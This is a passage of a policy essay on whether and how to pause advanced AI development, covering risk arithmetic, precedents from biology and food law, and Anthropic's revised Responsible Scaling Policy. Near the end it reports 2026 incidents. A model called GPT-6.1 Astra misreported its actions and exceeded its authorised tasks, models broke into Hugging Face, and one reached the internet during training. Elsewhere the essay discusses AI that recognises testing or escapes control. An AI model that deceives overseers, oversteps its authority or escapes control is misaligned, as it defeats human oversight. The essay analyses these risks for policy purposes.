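Suppose another year of research would cut p from 10 per cent to 9. If b is 0.1 per cent, the delay removes one percentage point of risk and adds 0.09 points. Delay would instead increase the total risk if b were above about 1.1 per cent, or if research slowed until it removed less than 0.09 points a year. The second case matters for anyone who wants developers to wait for near-certain safety, because the last small reductions in risk may take decades.

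AI could raise b by making biological weapons easier to produce. Bostrom thinks this is a reason to keep a late pause short, while Carlsmith thinks it is a reason to pause earlier, before the dangerous tools exist. Carlsmith also notes that weaker AI systems might help people reduce the other dangers during a pause. He adds that the first years after a safe superintelligence arrives could still be dangerous, in which case b is smaller than it seems.

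Medical progress could also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom estimates that if doctors were about to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would bring no more risk of death than a delay of under 10 years does today. Rodriguez points out that people could go on using existing models in medicine and research during a pause on stronger ones, so the pause would forgo only the benefits that the stronger models would have added.

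### Who would control the pause

All these calculations assume that someone can stop AI development and restart it at the right moment. Carlsmith worries most about what this person or institution might do with that power.

He is fairly relaxed about regulation within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve each new stage of development while companies kept competing. Rival countries have no neutral body to do this job. To judge whether an American system was safe, international inspectors would need to see how it worked, and the American government would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass the details home. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their projects into one, or by letting one country enforce the rules through military superiority. Either would put enormous power in very few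 hands.

Even a voluntary slowdown raises a smaller version of the worry that restraint may concentrate power. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) supports slowing down but finds it natural to suspect that AI companies want a cosy cartel. Carlsmith responds to the larger worry by pointing out that unrestrained development may also concentrate power, in whichever company or government gets ahead. A pause might give countries time to build checks against that. Which effect is larger depends on the design of the pause, and he leaves the question open.

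Bostrom thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so it would be short.

### Careful and careless rivals

If only careful developers stop, others may overtake them. Rodriguez observes that every week a company waits, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic gave a similar competitive reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The loss could be much worse between countries. Carlsmith fears that restraint by democracies could let authoritarian governments use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance, and he thinks some advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss this risk.

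He uses invented numbers to show that two rivals need not race. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, your country has a reason to rush too, because that lowers the risk from 60 per cent to 50. But if the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50. Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to wait can be enough to keep both waiting.

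This works only if both governments believe in the danger, since one that doesn't will rush whatever the other does. Still, it shows that the fear of losing ground applies mainly to stopping alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Scott Alexander complains that public debate has hardly got beyond the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. Racing can also be dangerous for the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that America's adversaries may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat.

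### Hidden progress and sudden catch-up

An agreement to pause would probably rely on limiting computing power, because large data centres and the factories that make advanced chips are hard to hide. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months. If the leader stops, a secret project with a fraction f of the leader's computing power catches up in

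8 × log₂(1/f) months

A project with a tenth of the computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 53. Ho and colleagues estimate that the halving time could be between 5 and 14 months, so the first project might need between 17 and 47 months.

Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, although automated research could speed up progress. To be confident that no secret project existed anywhere, governments would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. He concludes that limits on computing power might hold for a few years but probably not for decades, and that the early years are the most useful for safety research anyway.

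The same hidden progress could make the end of a pause dangerous. If algorithms kept improving at that rate for five years, developers who restarted with their old chips could do what would have taken about 180 times as much computing power before the pause. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively, without people having had a chance to get used to the systems in between. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting the pause in steps. Carlsmith favours this approach for a different reason. He does not expect researchers to solve the safety problem once and for all during a single pause, so he wants developers to meet a safety standard before each new stage.

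Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If it exempts national security, the work may move into military projects with less public oversight. These risks are reasons to be careful about when a pause happens and what it covers, but he does not estimate how likely they are.

### Too much restraint or too little

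In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks that people who worry about getting the rules exactly right have lost their sense of proportion. She considers the harm from regulating AI too much minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She thinks badly designed rules often just slow AI down by accident, so she counts most of their harm as harm from too much regulation.

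If only living people count, the harm from too much restraint is not minuscule. About 600 million people would die during ten years of needless delay, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented some of those deaths. Launching too early could kill all 8 billion people, about 13 times as many. On these figures, ten years of unnecessary caution is roughly as bad as an extra 7.5 per cent chance of extinction. If future generations also count, Grace's claim that the harm is minuscule becomes much stronger, provided that the restraint eventually ends and does no other lasting damage. Her argument does not cover restraint that leads to a worldwide surveillance state or a war over secret data centres, because the harm would then go beyond delay.

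Grace thinks there is little risk of an extremely long pause, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, arguing that recent progress has depended on a surge of investment that would be hard to revive once a pause had scared investors away. But wolajacy accepts that computing would keep getting cheaper, so a superintelligence would take less money to build each year. Losing investors therefore seems more likely to cause a long delay than a permanent end. A permanent ban is more likely under a strict worldwide agreement, which Bostrom notes would leave nowhere for development to continue.

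Too little restraint now could also lead to excessive restrictions on AI later. Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a furious public reaction and excessive regulation.

Carlsmith accepts that the harms of a pause could outweigh its benefits, even while a significant risk from AI remains. He still wants governments and companies to build the ability to stop if evidence shows that they must, which he calls the brakes. His main reason is that safety research takes time, and there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only if developers slow down. He says that anyone who accepts that such cases exist but opposes any preparation for them is in effect planning to die in them. Building the ability to stop also lets people decide later whether to use it.

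He doesn't think the present lack of political support settles the matter, because opinion could change quickly as AI starts to transform people's lives. The Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people in the Second World War once they understood the threat. He also doesn't want everyone worried about AI to work only on a ban, because a pause will probably be too short to help unless researchers use it to learn how to make AI safe.

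Building the capacity to restrain AI development carries some of the same risks as using it. An agency that can shut down data centres around the world could abuse that power before any emergency arises. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent, and giving their powers an expiry date.

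## What happened when other fields chose between limits and bans?

Biologists and lawmakers have already had to choose between managing a hazard and refusing to create it. In the 1970s, geneticists paused some experiments, then resumed most of them under strict rules. In 1958, the US Congress banned cancer-causing food additives at any dose. Since 2024, many biologists have argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist.

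### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they divide.

The controversy began in 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning an experiment to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

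Three years later Berg chaired a committee that published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its 11 signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until they had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might end some worthwhile research.

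Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. They still had few data on the danger. They agreed to resume most of the work, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels:

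| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect very little danger | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new DNA should not make the microbe much more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | The result might cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria |
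| High | The harm could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the conference's main technical contribution. Scientists could alter a strain so that it would die outside the laboratory, and the participants expected this to make experiments many orders of magnitude safer.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines. To qualify for the second of three levels of biological containment, scientists had to show that the inserted DNA would survive outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million. By the 3/p rule, showing this requires testing about 300 million bacteria and finding no survivors. Less than a millilitre of dense culture contains that many, so biologists could test a very low limit directly,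 which AI developers cannot do for catastrophic failures.

NIH still forbade six classes of experiment, which Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or certain tumour viruses
- deliberately inserting genes for very powerful toxins
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
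- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- spreading drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, where this could make a treatment useless
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make harmful products, unless NIH's advisory committee granted an exception

Singer concedes that the strictest containment might have been enough even for dangerous organisms. NIH still banned experiments with them because the harm would be too great if containment failed. The guidelines therefore managed the risk of most experiments and banned the few whose worst outcomes seemed intolerable.

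NIH soon loosened its rules. As Talbot recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, experts at a 1977 workshop agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered most containment levels and exempted the safest experiments. It then revised the guidelines about every three months. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy*, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and most such work was unregulated.

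The seven-month moratorium taught scientists little about the danger because the experiments were on hold, but it gave them time to agree on rules and to think of weakening the bacteria. Most of the knowledge came later, from experiments under containment and from studies of the risk. The moratorium is a good precedent for starting with strict limits and relaxing them as evidence arrives, but a weaker one for expecting a pause to settle whether a technology is safe.

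The good record also does not show that the pause was a mistake. In 1974 nobody could have known how the experiments would turn out, and the later record offers little evidence about any experiments that the rules prevented. Distillations, a history magazine, quotes Berg as saying in 1977 that the letter had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

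He had reason to hesitate, because the letter started a political fight over who should decide. Critics objected that scientists were setting policy on a matter of public concern. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for six months while a citizens' board studied them. The board, whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. It recommended letting the work continue under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Federal law therefore did not require private companies to follow the guidelines, though many did voluntarily.

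### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress chose to ban food additives that cause cancer. Under the Delaney Clause, named after Congressman James Delaney, no additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. For other harms, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required "reasonable certainty of no harm". Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) points out that this standard had never meant zero risk.

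The FDA could decide whether a study showed that an additive caused cancer. Once it decided that the additive did, neither the dose nor the benefits mattered. The FDA's parent department had opposed a specific ban on carcinogens until Congress confirmed that the agency had this scientific discretion.

The rule became harder to apply as chemists learned to detect smaller traces. Suppose a residue of one part per million gives people a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and the risk is proportional to the dose. At one part per billion the risk is 1 in 10 million. Food with this lower level is legal while instruments can detect only parts per million, and becomes illegal once a better instrument detects the carcinogen, although nobody's risk has changed.

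An exception for drugs given to farm animals explicitly tied the limit to what tests could detect. Farmers could use a carcinogenic drug if approved tests found no residue of it in the meat. The FDA wanted to treat a residue as absent when the risk was insignificant, but in 1995 the Justice Department advised that the agency could not do so once a test had detected the residue.

*A Legislative History of the Pesticide Residues Amendment of 1954* explains that regulators weighed risk against the need for an adequate food supply when they set pesticide limits for raw crops. The Delaney Clause applied to processed food if its residue exceeded the raw-crop limit. A pesticide could therefore be legal on grapes but illegal in raisins, because drying concentrated it. The clause could also block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older one that was dangerous in other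 ways.

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt pesticides with insignificant cancer risks, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the plain words of the Delaney Clause did not allow this. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "reasonable certainty" of no harm from them in both raw and processed food. The House passed the bill 417 to 0.

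The environmental writer Meadows (1996) said the clause had "expired", but it still applies to other food additives, colourings and animal drugs. The FDA later had to act against several synthetic flavours because rodents developed tumours after eating extraordinarily large amounts of them. According to FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*, the agency openly disagreed with the result, maintaining that the flavours were safe as people used them. Meadows had a better point about pesticides. She thought industry had defeated zero tolerance long before 1996, and that the law's clear language had deceived people into thinking their food was free of carcinogens.

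A law that banned any AI model capable of a dangerous answer would have the same defect. As testing methods improved, testers would find such answers in more models each year, even if the models were getting safer. The comparison is weaker for rare failures. A tiny trace of a carcinogen usually poses a tiny risk, but an attacker who finds a rare failure in a model can repeat it at will, and a model with a rarely seen tendency to escape control might need only one opportunity. AI regulators therefore can't assume that a failure is unimportant just because it took a long search to find.

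### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which called for nobody to create mirror bacteria. Some had hoped to make the bacteria themselves one day, and most had doubted at first that the risk was serious. They came to fear that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise the bacteria, and that few natural predators would keep their numbers down. They could not rule out lethal infections across many species and permanent damage to ecosystems.

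They argued against relying on containment partly because laboratories have accidents even at the highest level of containment, through human error and faulty equipment. Scientists could make the bacteria unable to survive outdoors, but evolution or a mistake might defeat that safeguard, and someone with bad intentions might remove it. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could protect whole ecosystems. The group also saw little reason to take the risk, because the useful products of mirror biology are individual mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living organism.

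The Asilomar scientists had relied on the same safeguard, bacteria that die outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues reject it for mirror bacteria because the harm would be too great if it failed, the same reason NIH gave in 1976 for its six forbidden classes. They would keep mirror bacteria forbidden unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create them. They want no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules for other purposes.

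Not every expert is convinced the danger is so large. At a workshop in September 2025, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing and that experts held varying views. Another thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk. In October 2026 the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* said that nobody could confirm some of the feared effects without creating the bacteria. Cohen and his coauthors found the same difficulty with advanced AI agents, where the decisive test might itself cause the disaster.

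Researchers could still reduce some of that ignorance under a ban on mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues propose studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which doesn't require a living mirror organism. If immune systems responded well, the case for a ban would be weaker.

Official bodies have since moved towards avoiding the creation of mirror life. In February 2026, the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* found few foreseeable benefits and warned that treatments would be limited. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and urged governments to agree on red lines well before anyone could create such an organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a global moratorium.

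In July 2026, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) prohibited US federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in research rules, notes that the policy does not ban all privately funded work, and that Congress would have to pass a law to do so. There is also no binding worldwide ban.

Scientists mostly agree about the organism but disagree about how early research towards it should stop. An early limit leaves more room for error but might block useful medicines. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of broad frameworks meant to anticipate every danger. Narrow limits would protect more research, but the people writing them would also have to anticipate every route to the organism.

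Estimates in 2024 put mirror life at least a decade away. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that an AI model more powerful than any existing one could shorten that time considerably. Waiting for early warnings might leave too little time to act. A RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that such warnings are few and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

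### How the cases compare with AI

| | Recombinant DNA | Food additives | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people study the hazard on a small scale? | Yes | Yes, in animals | Only through separate molecules | Yes for weak systems, doubtful for systems able to escape |
| Could people reverse the harm? | Nobody knew in 1974 | They could stop the exposure but not undo the cancers | Probably not | Sometimes |
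| How much benefit would restraint lose? | Some months of certain research | Usually little | Very little | Possibly a great deal |
| Who had to agree? | A small research community and its funders | One legislature | Everyone able to create the bacteria | All leading developers, or their governments |

The Asilomar approach suits AI best where developers can study a weak agent in isolation and loosen its limits as evidence accumulates. But biologists had two advantages over AI developers. Laboratories used the same strain of *E. coli* for years, so what they learned about it stayed relevant, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Some AI models also recognise when they are being tested, which bacteria cannot do.

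Whether people can reverse the harm depends on the AI system. A developer can withdraw a chatbot it runs on its own computers, much as the FDA can withdraw an additive, although some users may already have been permanently harmed. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, nobody can recall every copy. Those copies still need computers and electricity, which people can cut off, whereas a microbe might find food almost anywhere. That difference would shrink if an AI agent could acquire computers for itself and defend its access to them.

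AI differs most from mirror bacteria in how much people would lose by not building it. Gardiner's precautionary principle applies only if people care little about the gains they give up, and mirror bacteria meet that condition far better than superintelligence does. Recombinant DNA also had great promise, but the pause in research was short and covered only some experiments. Berg and Singer recall that useful products took longer than expected anyway, because the experiments were harder than scientists had thought.

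Allowing mirror molecules while banning mirror organisms is a little like allowing narrow AI models for drug research while banning superintelligence. The line is clearer in biology because an organism either reproduces or doesn't. Regulators have no comparable test for when an AI agent is capable enough to escape control, and one general-purpose model may provide both the benefits and the danger.

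The 1974 agreement was also easier to reach. The scientists belonged to one profession, depended largely on public funders and had no commercial products to defend. When Congress acted on food additives, it could protect American consumers whatever other countries did. A ban on mirror bacteria has to hold everywhere, because one release could endanger the whole world, but hardly anyone wants to break it. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that Kate Adamala, one of the scientists behind the 2024 call, said in 2025 that virtually everyone who had been interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to.

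Fewer organisations can train a leading AI model than could do genetic experiments in 1974, which by itself should make an agreement easier. But each developer and government has a strong reason to continue if it doubts that its rivals will stop. Public funders also have much less influence over AI companies, which raise their money from customers and investors. NIH could enforce its 1976 guidelines by withholding grants, but a government that wanted AI companies to stop would need to pass a law or control their supply of chips.

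## Can a developer promise to stop when its safeguards fall short?

An AI company can promise in advance, without waiting for a law, to stop if its safeguards fall behind its models. This conditional pause makes restraint the last step of risk management, used when the other steps fail.

For the company with the pathogen problem, the promise would work like this:

1. **Threshold.** The company names an ability that would be too dangerous without better protection, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen.
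2. **Test.** It checks its models for that ability as they improve.
3. **Required safeguard.** It specifies the protection that a model with this ability needs, such as filters that attackers cannot reliably get around and security that keeps thieves from copying the model.
4. **Stop.** If a model reaches the threshold before the protection is ready, the company stops training and releasing stronger models until it is.

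People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a promise to stop when safeguards fall short, because those who expect no danger don't think they will ever have to stop.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out numbered "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work could not keep up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and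 Jonas Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer to avoid stopping too late. Tests were meant to give a warning while a model still had only about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it would reach the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that its methods could not support confident predictions of this kind and that it relied on rough ones.

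The promise also had an exception from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, went much further. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and would in that case press the US government to regulate. Many people still took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

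Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | In use since May 2025 | Kept, whatever competitors do |
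| Security against theft by governments | Required at a later level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risk of misalignment acceptable | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
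| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can already make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard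 at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but might not delay.

These promises do not cover a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation Anthropic most fears. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the two promises may never apply.

Anthropic made three smaller revisions in the following months. Version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has also met some of its roadmap goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated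 system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before the target date.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the public's safety depends on all developers together. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

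An example with two developers shows the competitive part of the argument. The scores below are invented and measure how good each result is for a developer, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer pauses** | Careful 3, rival 3 | Careful 0, rival 4 |
| **Careful developer continues** | Careful 4, rival 0 | Careful 1, rival 1 |

Each developer gains a point by continuing, whatever the other does. But if both continue, each ends up with 1 point instead of the 3 each would have had if both had stopped. This is harder to solve than Carlsmith's example of two countries, in which each preferred to wait if the other waited.

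An unconditional promise to pause does not help, because the rival then gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If the careful developer instead promises to pause if and only if its rival does, the rival gets 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it should pause. This is a good reason to prefer promises that depend on competitors' actions, as some of Anthropic's now do. However, such a promise works only if the rival can check that the careful developer has paused and believes that it will keep its word.

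The scores do not show whether the public is safer. Suppose the careful developer's models have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's an independent 6 per cent. If both continue, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.94, or about 7.9 per cent. If the careful developer stops and the rival carries on as before, the risk falls to 6 per cent. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the rival's risk by nearly a third, to above 7.9 per cent.

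A careful developer's pause could increase the risk from a rival if the developer's research and example were restraining that rival. This is more plausible for a pause of several years than for one of a few weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. If a careful developer's progress makes its rivals hurry, pausing might reduce their risk as well as its own.

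Anthropic has a stronger case where one company cannot build the required safeguard on its own. Its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) cites a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting models from the most capable government hackers. RAND judged the highest level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until that protection is ready would amount to a ban of unknown length. That may be the right policy for a sufficiently dangerous model, but a company should understand the commitment before making it.

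### Expensive thresholds

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose that a dangerous model without extra safeguards would cost a company 100 in lawsuits and lost reputation, and that the safeguards would prevent this loss but cost 10. The company gains by declaring the threshold crossed once it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10 per cent. If the declaration also triggers a pause that costs another 50, the chance has to exceed 60 per cent, so a stricter promise can lead a self-interested company to act later.

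This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. By its account, it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with people take so long that stronger models are available before the results arrive. Anthropic says it was cautious in such cases and added the safeguards. But its own doubts made it harder to persuade other companies and governments that a threshold had been crossed, and persuading them had been one purpose of having thresholds.

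Two weeks before it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. There is no evidence that the consequences of crossing the threshold influenced the decision, but a company that judges its own model subjectively cannot easily prove that they didn't. Letting outsiders make the decision would help. Anthropic instead weakened the requirements that apply once a model crosses the threshold, which gives the company less reason to deny a danger but also means it has to do less after admitting one.

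### From absolute to marginal risk

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic assessed whether its safeguards kept the risk from its own models acceptable. Version 3.0 also lets the company consider marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the risk that already exists. The two assessments can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model leads to a pandemic, and it estimates the chance for its new model at 1 in 1,000. It holds the model back. A month later, a rival releases an equally dangerous model to the same customers. Anyone who wants help with a pathogen can now get it from the rival, so the company estimates that its own release would add only a 1 in 20,000 chance. If the company counts only the risk it adds, the release is now acceptable, although the model is as dangerous as before and the public is in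 more danger.

Anthropic requires extra steps when a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, which would make the argument harder to use quietly. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. If the company also judges that the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

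However, they do not make the comparison reliable. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack enough information about competitors to know which of its promises applies. Its definition of marginal risk also counts the risks from other AI systems as "unavoidably posed", although some of their developers might stop if Anthropic did.

### Whether honesty is better than a stronger promise

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because it dropped the promise, but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other protections. They prefer the last option because they think honesty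 about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

They also value the reports on models that Anthropic uses only internally, since a model can be dangerous before its release, and they point out that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in use. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. If a company has promised to pause, breaking the promise would cause a public outcry, and keeping it would send a credible signal of danger. Neither would happen if the company instead published a report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified a release. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the reports. They also point out that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress, when it could at least have promised minimum staffing for safety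 work.

Their defence is convincing if Anthropic's only alternative was a promise it would have broken, but less convincing as a defence of promising so little. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had himself tied up because he expected to lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens and steer towards them. A company under commercial pressure has a similar reason to limit its later choices.

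Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the promise in practice, but argues that people had relied on the earlier promises and that abandoning them makes future coordination harder. This is a serious problem because, as in the two-developer example, a promise to pause if a rival pauses works only if the rival believes it, and a company that has rewritten one promise will find it harder to convince others of the next.

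### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built and planned to release in October, after tests found it was more deceptive than its predecessor. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, though it was not the first. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was.

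The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch when a model fails its safety tests, even with competitors close behind. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop development. The model already existed, so holding it back reduced the public's exposure without removing the hazard. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The company kept working on the Astra line and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and whose danger was uncertain, just after a rival had taken the lead.

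### Pauses in training

Developers did also stop some training in 2026:

| When | Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training of advanced models | Two weeks, and longer for some large runs | Its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
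| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its strongest models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

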